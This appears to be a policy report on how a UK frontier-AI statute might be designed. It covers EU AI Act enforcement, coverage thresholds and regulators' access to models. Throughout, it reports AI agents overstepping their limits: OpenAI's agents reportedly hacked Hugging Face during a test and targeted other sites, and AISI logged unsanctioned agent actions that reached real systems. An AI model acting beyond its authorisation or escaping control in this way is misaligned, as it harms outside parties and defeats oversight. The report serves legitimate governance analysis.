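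Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties, ignored an information request or gave a misleading answer, refused access for an evaluation, or disobeyed an order under Article 93. Some coverage cites higher figures from other parts of the Act, such as the 7% of turnover in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

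The AI Office has sources of information besides companies' own accounts. Staff and contractors can report a developer anonymously through a whistleblower tool, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Firms that build on someone else's model can complain about its provider under Article 89(2), as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. The public also has a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

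### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this must be wrong, because Virkkunen discussed the requests in an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August.

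In that interview, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen described two groups of requests. Some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not write to every such developer, because it had already been in close contact with some. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that had not published the required training summary. Some later reports used the figure of 30 for the safety questions, which makes the safety inquiry look much wider than it was.

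It is unclear how binding these first requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding. Euractiv also reported that companies must answer, but said the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not answering. Mätzler gives the letters' title as "Simple request for information", which suggests they were the milder first step. In other areas of EU enforcement, a company can decline to answer a simple request, though it risks a fine if its reply is misleading, and only a formal decision compels it to answer.

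In September attention moved to incident reporting. OpenAI had told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, but it made no formal report about RubyGems, an online software library that its agents had targeted in May. Independent researchers revealed the episode and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had turned into a message board. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The Commission had by then warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, but its spokesman did not accuse OpenAI of a breach.

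In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relaying Euronews' account, reported that the two companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but she told the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects she had listed in August. The October reports may therefore describe the August letters rather than a new step.

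"Investigation" may also overstate what had happened by then. The Commission had only asked for information, and by mid-October it had not found a breach or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. It was still reviewing companies' replies. It was also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

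### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU has delayed some of its AI rules, but this did not give frontier developers more time. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also outlaws, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual imagery of people who have not agreed to it, or imagery of child sexual abuse.

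The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. The Commission's official text marks Omnibus amendments and shows none in Article 53. Lawfare's earlier analysis, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found that the proposed delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers under Articles 91 to 93.

The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office's control over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to Mondaq, officials investigating these products can inspect a company's premises and interview people there. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power for the model itself, so investigators examining the model behind a chatbot might have to rely on written requests or seek access for an evaluation.

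### Criticisms and the Commission's replies

The Act may not cover internal tests, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models at that stage. The Article 2(8) exclusion does not apply to tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to run its test in isolation. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that this gap leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

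The Commission rejects this. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes one official who accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, went slightly further, saying that enforcement could begin "from the testing phase" if a provider lost control of a model that affected the EU market.

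The Act's text only partly supports this reading. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a developer whose model escapes from a test has not clearly supplied it to anyone. Article 55 helps the Commission by mentioning risks that stem from development, but it binds only providers of models that meet the Act's definition. The Commission's case would be easier if the escaped model were already on the market, because the exclusion for testing ends at release. A British bill could avoid this problem by stating that its duties apply during training and internal deployment.

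The rules on reporting incidents have a similar weakness. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may not qualify. The RubyGems case suggests the same. If a company can reasonably doubt that an incident counts as serious, regulators may first hear of it from outsiders.

Another complaint is that victims have little recourse. The EU shelved planned liability rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers responsible for harm. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that it was unclear who would ultimately be responsible if a provider sold a model that then hacked a website. He also pointed out that EU laws on cybersecurity and data protection cover some of the same risks.

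Benifei thinks the Act correctly anticipated agents escaping control, but he doubts that the AI Office can enforce it. AFP put the office's staff at about 125, while Agence Europe gave 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare. The Commission also draws on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported. Panel members can advise on a difficult evaluation, but they don't replace full-time staff who read model reports and follow up on late answers.

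Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose" and said they had already made companies give information to regulators, though he declined to provide details. His claim that companies have given information is plausible, since the AI Office sent its requests within weeks of gaining that power, but nobody outside the Commission can yet judge the quality of the answers.

The EU has also had trouble obtaining models. AFP reported that US export control orders delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos for months. The AI Office can now fine a company that refuses access, but it cannot lift a US order that forbids the company to grant access. An EU official, speaking anonymously, said the same thing could happen again.

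## Which models and developers would a UK statute cover?

Ministers have described the companies they have in mind only loosely. Labour's manifesto spoke of a "handful", and in 2024 the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* referred to a "small number of organisations". A statute would need a test that a company's lawyers could apply to a particular model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. British proposals also consider a model's capabilities and its developer's wealth, or let someone in authority name the models covered.

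Some proposals would reach far beyond frontier models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* proposes sorting AI systems by level of risk, with lighter duties for low-risk ones. Lord Holmes wants "AI responsible officers across business", according to the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Such laws would cover ordinary employers and shops as well as OpenAI, but the committee's version would still need a risk threshold for the heaviest duties.

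Ministers may also have meant to leave out existing models. In evidence on the UK Parliament website, a witness quoted the government as saying the planned bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

### Training compute

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* that training any model above 10^25 FLOP should require a licence. The EU uses the same threshold to impose extra duties, such as notifying the Commission and evaluating the model, but does not require a licence. ControlAI would also license data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. A data centre running at that rate would need more than three years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so this licence would cover many operators that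 could not train a frontier model in any practical time.

A compute threshold can be applied before anyone can test the model, and it also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that each does so only once or twice a year.

The choice of compute threshold greatly affects which models a statute would cover. By the formula applied earlier to Llama 3.1, training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold but below the 10^26 set in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A developer would have to train a model of the same size on about 42 trillion tokens to cross 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes Biden's order as the first working example of a compute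 threshold. President Trump has since revoked the order.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that catalogues AI models, has published estimates for many real models. The table shows two of these estimates beside two results from the formula.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), Epoch estimate | about 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
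| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025), Epoch estimate | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Outsiders can check such figures easily only when a developer publishes its parameter and token counts, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. Developers of the closed frontier models of 2026 have not published these counts, and outsiders have no reliable estimates. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies do not necessarily track the exact amount themselves. A British regulator would therefore depend on developers to tell it which of them the law covered, and the statute would have to require developers to keep records and hand them over.

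### Why compute has become a weaker proxy

Training compute was a reasonable guide to capability while developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. They now also improve results by using more compute when a model answers a question, a stage called inference. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning or attempt a problem many times and select the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reports that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

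With enough of this extra computation, a model below a legal threshold could match one above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper also compared existing compute rules and found that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

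Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, causes a similar problem. The small model gains much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. A distilled model similar to the 8-billion-parameter model in the table would fall below one-tenth of the EU threshold, even if the large model was far above it. Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further for a particular purpose), reusing components of existing models or expanding a model they already have.

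Newer models do not always use more training compute than older ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company had focused more on the later stages of training. A compute threshold just below GPT-4.5's level could therefore have missed GPT-5, the better model. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary.

Several papers suggest ways to fix compute thresholds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* proposes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for any model and a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers counting all the compute used to develop and run a model, and making cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services responsible for noticing when a customer uses a very large amount. It acknowledges that this may fail if dangerous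 uses don't need unusual amounts of compute. Cloud companies also couldn't detect someone running an open-weight model on private machines.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests combining the two quantities in one score, a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Here *a* and *b* are weights, and a tenfold increase in either kind of compute adds a fixed amount to the score. The paper calls this an imperfect approximation. It would be awkward as law, because inference compute depends on how each customer uses the model, so the statute could cover a model for one customer but not for another. The two-line rule would be easier to apply, since the developer knows both facts before release. But it would cover many more companies, and lawyers would argue about what counts as training a model to reason.

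### Measured capability

In 2024, the Conservative government considered initial thresholds that could be based on forecasts of a system's capabilities, with training compute and capability as the two indicators, according to Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*. Ropes & Gray's *UK government develops its AI regulation framework* reports that the government gave no figures for either and said other factors might matter too.

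A capability test would select models by the dangerous abilities that worry ministers. It would cover a small distilled model that can attack a bank and could exempt a large model that can do nothing dangerous. ControlAI wants to use capability to cover models below its compute threshold. It would prohibit certain abilities in models of any size, including copying themselves without authorisation and escaping from the environment in which they run.

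A developer cannot know whether its model meets a capability threshold until it has tested the model. If the statute requires testing only from developers whose models are already covered, other developers have a reason not to test. The result also depends on the method, since a model may fail a task when given one minute but complete it when given an hour. The statute could solve the first problem by using compute to determine who has to test, and the test results to determine who owes the heavier duties. This would still miss a small model that met the capability threshold if its developer had no reason to suspect that it did.

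### Revenue, training cost and users

The Tony Blair Institute proposed in 2024 that a bill should start with "well-resourced developers" and exempt those with few resources. It discussed a threshold of $100 million in training costs, the figure in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. The institute noted that training costs may fall, and that someone could build a small model specifically to do harm. It therefore preferred a threshold that combines several measures, such as compute and cost, and changes over time.

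OpenAI has also argued for rules that concentrate on the biggest AI companies, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. The article points out that OpenAI has an interest in this, because wealthy developers can absorb the cost of independent testing more easily than smaller rivals. A rule that applied only to the wealthiest developers would protect those rivals from that cost.

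None of the main British proposals sets a revenue threshold. A regulator could check revenue against published accounts, and a threshold would exempt universities and most start-ups. On its own, it would miss a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing, and would cover a supermarket chain that trained a small model to forecast demand. California's 2025 law on frontier AI avoids the second problem by reserving its fullest duties for developers that have both used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in a year.

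The number of users has even less support in Britain as a test for which frontier models to cover, although the EU lets the Commission consider it when designating a model as posing systemic risk. It suits harms that grow with the audience, such as manipulation, but it is a poor guide to the risk of a cyber attack or a biological weapon, where one user may be enough. A model that only its developer's staff can use also has no public users to count.

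### Designation by a minister or regulator

A statute could let someone name the models it covers instead of relying on a numerical threshold. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants duties for "designated high-risk systems", according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The committee lists the lack of defined risk thresholds as a weakness ministers must correct, so they would still have to decide what "high-risk" means.

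British legislative drafting already uses designation. Mondaq's *The UK's New Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the bill covers specifically designated "critical suppliers" and automatically covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner's business. A frontier AI statute could likewise use a numerical threshold for most cases and designation for exceptions.

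A power to designate models could cover a small, dangerous model without covering large, harmless ones. However, the government cannot designate a model it has not heard of, and a company might release its model while officials were still collecting evidence. A minister might also hesitate to name an American company's model during a trade dispute, whereas an automatic threshold would not require the minister to decide.

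*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests a different fallback, partly to reach foreign developers. It proposes a clause covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. The clause would not need a list or a numerical threshold, but a company would have to guess how a court might read "substantial" and "foreseeable". That makes it better suited to emergencies than to routine paperwork.

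### Open-weight models

An open-weight model can meet a compute or capability test as easily as a closed one, but a revenue test may miss it because the developer can give the model away. Even if the statute covers the original developer, other people may run the model, remove its safeguards and use it in ways the developer never sees. Caputo and colleagues observe that this makes it harder to attribute harm to the developer. They recommend that the government offer free evaluations and safety certification to bring these developers into the regime without great expense.

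The Tony Blair Institute found in 2024 that open release had so far brought significant benefits to research and innovation, and wanted a high standard of evidence before any restriction. The Commons committee was more concerned that released models cannot be recalled, and included weak safeguards for them in its list of ten gaps. The two positions are compatible if the statute covers open-weight models above the threshold and places the main checks before publication, when the developer can still act on the results. Exempting all open-weight models would be much harder to defend, because a company could then avoid the statute by publishing its model's weights.

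### Modified models

Many firms fine-tune another company's model. Most of these changes are harmless, such as teaching a chatbot the language of insurance claims, but some remove safeguards or add dangerous skills. ControlAI would require an "application licence" for products that use a licensed model, with automatic approval where the change brings no significant increase in capability. This is a broad requirement for a small problem, since the thousands of British businesses that build products on frontier models would all need a licence, even if approval were automatic.

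The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants duties to depend on a firm's role in the supply chain and the seriousness of the risk, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The Commons committee wants a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a firm as the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter example, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for a new model. Almost no customer would use that much, so the rule protects ordinary businesses. But fine-tuning that removes safeguards can take far less compute, so the Commons committee's proposed test for a material change would catch more of these modifications.

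### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use its best model for months without selling it. A statute would miss that model if coverage depended on users or began at the point of sale. A test based on compute would cover it from the start of training. The Commons committee explicitly wants controls on internal deployment as well as on training and testing.

A Californian expert panel went into more detail in November 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would let the state limit the use of AI to design AI. A British statute could adapt the first idea to decide which models it covers. A model would be covered once its developer relied on it heavily for research, whether or not the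 public could use it.

### Agents built on several models

An AI agent may use several models and may pass work to other companies' agents. OpenAI said a combination of its models had breached Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. If a statute attached every duty to a single model, the developer and the regulator could end up arguing about which model was responsible.

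Adding up the computation does not solve this. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains that an agent can store intermediate results for another agent to retrieve later, without anyone knowing how much computation produced them. Some agents also keep learning as they work, so their training has no clear end. The paper proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines count several AI systems as one if they work together towards a high-risk purpose, so that a company cannot escape the rules by splitting its product into parts. A UK statute could apply the same principle to frontier developers. It would work well when one company controlled all the parts, as OpenAI did, and poorly when an agent combined models from several companies with no overall operator.

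### The Act or secondary legislation?

The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 for leaving thresholds out of the Act because any number will go out of date. As chips become cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more developers, and as training methods improve, dangerous models can fall below it. The institute wanted experts to be consulted on the thresholds. It took contributions from staff at Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, companies that such rules would cover, though it notes that contributing did not imply endorsement.

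Ministers made the same case in March 2026 for the power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI. De Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* reports that Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told peers that no stable technological line separated one kind of chatbot from another and that "flexibility is essential". Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, objected that the power would let "one person in one department" rewrite rules that Parliament had debated for years, and that it "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". A frontier statute could have both faults, because a minister free to choose the threshold could set it too high for any company to reach, or never set it.

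The new clause on AI agents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill shows how much uncertainty a broad power can leave. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, according to Miller's November 2026 opinion article, *Cyber security*. The MP Chi Onwurah asked for a concrete example, but the minister suggested he might need to reply by letter.

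Commentators have also disagreed about whom the measure would affect. Before the government published the clause, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the published clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* had already said that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and what counted as "frontier".

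Parliament could keep more control without setting every number itself. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft aimed at a much more drastic ban, contains some useful provisions for this. It would require the minister to specify compute and certain dangerous capabilities in regulations. Adding further capabilities would need a vote in both Houses. Before prescribing precautions for developers, the minister would have to give Parliament the evidence for them, and then review that assessment at least every six months.

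A frontier bill could put a starting threshold in the Act, as the cyber bill does for data centres, and let ministers change it only with the approval of both Houses. Developers would then know from the start whether the law applied to them. Parliament could still only accept or reject each change, but ministers would have to explain in public why the law would start or stop covering a company.

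## What information would developers have to give the government?

A statute has to specify what developers of the models it covers must give the government. Press reports in April 2024 said companies would have to share their algorithms, which could mean anything from a short notice to a complete copy of the model. If officials receive more information, they can check more for themselves, but a leak would do more damage.

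### From a training notice to a copy of the model

The lightest requirement is a notice that a company is about to train a large model. It might state the planned computation, the number of chips and the start date. An official could then estimate when the model will need testing. Suppose a developer reports a run of 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022:

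10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days

AISI would know to have testers ready in about two months, but not what the model could do. The notice would reveal the company's schedule and some of its spending, which rivals and investors would like to know, but it would not help anyone build the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order told the US Commerce Department to require notices of this kind. Companies also had to report their safety test results and how they protected their models' weights (the trained parameters).

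Documentation describes the model's design, its training data and the computation used to train it. Officials could use it to check whether a model crosses a legal threshold, or whether the developer removed research on dangerous viruses from the training data. But they could not tell from the design alone what the model can do. If the documentation leaked, a rival could get the results of months of expensive experiments. The source code of the training software would be even more useful to a rival, but it would be of little extra use to most officials because it does not contain the finished model.

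Test results show what the developer found when it tested the model for dangerous abilities. Summary scores are easy to read, but full transcripts and settings also show how thoroughly the developer tested. Transcripts can be hazardous, since one might contain a workable method for making a nerve agent. Officials who receive only results also depend on the developer's choice of tests.

To run their own tests, government testers need access to the working model, which can stay on the developer's computers. If its safeguards are on, testers see what a customer would see and can search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. This reveals little that wouldn't become public when the model is released a few weeks later. Testers can also measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but only with the safeguards off. These tests also show what someone who stole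 the model could do with it.

Access without safeguards carries more risk, because an outsider with a tester's password could use the same unrestricted model. Tests can also go wrong without an intruder. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 cyber test runs in July 2026. The agents used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and some reached real systems. AISI found no resulting harm outside the tests.

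Testers can learn the most from a model's weights. They can study the calculations inside the model, for example to look for signs that it behaves differently when it detects a test, and retrain it to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. But a copy of the weights is easy to carry away, because a model with 400 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up only 800 gigabytes and would fit on a portable drive.

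Testers can do much of this work without a copy of the model, because the developer can let them examine the weights on its own machines. A statute should therefore separate a right to examine a model from a right to hold it. Shared terms for levels of access would help. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, recommends black-box, grey-box and white-box tiers. Black-box testers see only the model's outputs. Grey-box testers see somewhat more, such as the model's written reasoning or the scores from filters that screen its answers, and white-box testers can examine its internals.

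### Voluntary access since 2023

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their new models before release. The agreement had no legal force and did not specify how much access governments would get. By April 2024, Politico was reporting that most of the leading companies had not provided this access.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the problem the next month. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee, as quoted by Computer Weekly, said only that it was "concerned" by suggestions that this had happened, and considered what would follow "if true". It asked the government to say which unreleased models AISI had tested, what AISI had found and whether developers had changed anything as a result. The committee's chair, Greg Clark,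 wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, according to a notice republished by Wired-Gov.

Access improved later that year. AISI and its American counterpart had agreed in April to test models jointly and share access to them, according to a notice from the AI Security Institute. By the end of 2024 they had published joint results from pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

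In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of much deeper access. OpenAI said AISI had tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The company gave AISI unreleased safeguard prototypes and versions of its models that did not refuse dangerous requests. It also let testers read its internal biosafety policies and the written reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse.

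Anthropic gave testers several versions of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, along with unprotected models and documents explaining how the safeguards worked. Anthropic said it restructured those safeguards because of one attack the testers found. Both accounts come from the companies themselves and concentrate on defences against misuse, but the grey-box access they describe goes well beyond what the companies had promised at Bletchley.

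An AISI researcher similarly said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. By then, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. It had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

Outsiders still can't tell which companies have kept their promise. Google DeepMind gave AISI access to Gemini 3 before release. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in a written question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. He replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament reproduces the answer). About 20 months earlier, Clark had asked for companies to be named. A statute could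 require the government to publish a list of the companies that gave access, and the list need not reveal anything about their models.

### Proposals to make access compulsory

The Ada Lovelace Institute's demands have grown since the voluntary system began. Its *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) made 18 recommendations to the government and to the taskforce that later became AISI. According to Tech Monitor, they included mandatory reporting by developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others build on. By July 2026 the institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing and set conditions for their release, according to MLex.

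Officials reading a mandatory report learn only what the developer knows and is willing to write down. If they also have access, they can look for something the developer has missed. The institute had already moved in this direction in August 2025, when it asked how the government could know whether a system was safe to deploy and compared AI with aviation and pharmaceuticals (MLex).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, and it listed the lack of statutory access among the ten gaps it identified. MPs had also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee proposed requiring developers of designated high-risk systems to give those evaluators "meaningful access".

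The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal would let a regulator compel access, while the committee's wording could also cover private testing firms. In either case, a bill would have to define "meaningful" access, because a developer might offer three days of black-box access and claim to have complied. The definition could specify how long testers have access and whether they can switch off the safeguards. It could also require the developer to supply the version it intends to release, since results from an early version may not apply to the released model.

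Burnham's principles could also allow closer access to developers. In an exchange with the Liaison Committee, published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister said the independent experts who check developers might be "embedded within the AI labs". An embedded expert could follow a model through training and hear about results that nobody had written up, without the model's weights leaving the developer. Burnham did not say that a British law would require this.

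An Australian parliamentary committee has gone further, recommending that evaluators have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee suggests that companies training models offshore could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. AISI's tests might then help a company comply with Australian law, even though they remain voluntary in Britain.

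An American bill introduced in November 2026 is more precise about timing. It would make developers give the National Security Agency access to certain models, and information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first release and again after a substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could go ahead if the government didn't finish in time. A similar deadline in British law would answer the complaint that an understaffed public body could hold up a product indefinitely.

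### How Ofcom's powers would translate

Ofcom, the communications regulator, already has similar powers under the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament could use as a model. Section 100 lets Ofcom issue an information notice, a legal demand for information that it needs for its online safety work. Ofcom must explain in the notice what it wants and why. A company that ignores the notice risks a fine, and knowingly giving false information is a criminal offence. Ofcom can also make the company name a senior manager who is responsible for the answer and may be prosecuted if the company does not answer properly.

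Ofcom can require a company to generate information as well as hand over existing documents. It can also require the company to let officials watch remotely, in real time, as its algorithms operate or undergo a test. Similar powers in a frontier AI statute would let a regulator order a developer to run a capability evaluation that it had skipped, and let officials watch the evaluation without taking a copy of the model. Officials can learn less from watching a test than from running one themselves, so the statute would need a separate right to use the model directly.

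Under section 104, Ofcom can commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the company must assist and pay. Ofcom either appoints the expert or approves the company's choice. Financial regulators have long used such reports to examine banks. An AI regulator could ask a biosecurity specialist to test a model on the developer's premises and report back, so the state would not need to employ experts in every field. Independence would be hard to ensure, since the few qualified firms may also want the developers as customers.

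Ofcom could not use its existing powers for this purpose. It may demand information only for its functions under the Act, and those do not include finding out whether an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon. An information notice also works only when the regulator knows what to ask for and whom to ask. A frontier AI law would therefore need to require developers to report new models automatically, so that the regulator could follow up with specific questions.

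### Trade secrets, leaks and goodwill

Developers have good commercial reasons to fear disclosure, but they sometimes treat publication and disclosure to government as the same thing. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may well have been right to keep those details from rivals, but that would not be a reason to keep them from a regulator with a legal duty of confidence.

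Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 bars Ofcom from disclosing information about a business that it obtained through its powers, unless the business consents or a listed exception applies. Breaking this rule is a criminal offence. Parliament could include the same rule in a law on frontier AI, although it would be hard to enforce against an official who joined one developer and remembered how a rival's model worked.

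A statute on frontier AI could protect developers' secrets from freedom of information requests. AISI is part of a government department, so anyone can ask for the information it holds. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts trade secrets, but officials must still weigh the company's interests against the public interest in disclosure, and a developer might not want to rely on that judgement. The Act also has an absolute exemption for information that another law forbids officials to disclose. If the frontier statute included a ban like the one that applies to Ofcom, the regulator could refuse a request for a developer's secrets without weighing the public interest. The public would then learn only what the regulator chose, or had a duty, to publish.

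The most serious objection is that the information could be stolen from the government. In 2025 hackers stole a large amount of personal data from the Legal Aid Agency, a British government body, and a foreign intelligence service would want frontier models far more than that data. Louise Marie Hurel, a RUSI researcher, said the risks of outside access "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. She was referring to leaked intellectual property, interference with the model and exploitation by hostile states.

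RUSI nevertheless recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical work. Its paper includes a matrix that relates levels of access to levels of risk, so that precautions can increase as testers get more access. A statute could apply the same idea by keeping the weights with the developer and requiring vetted staff and short-lived passwords for tests run without the model's safeguards. A breach of government systems would then not give a thief a working copy of the model, though the regulator could still lose hazardous transcripts.

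Compulsion might also reduce the help that developers now give AISI. They have shown it unfinished safeguards and explained how these work, but a company that receives a legal notice may have its lawyers answer only the question asked. The Commons committee's proposal to separate the regulator from AISI might preserve some of this cooperation. However, AISI would still give ministers technical evidence, so developers might assume that anything they told AISI would eventually reach the regulator.

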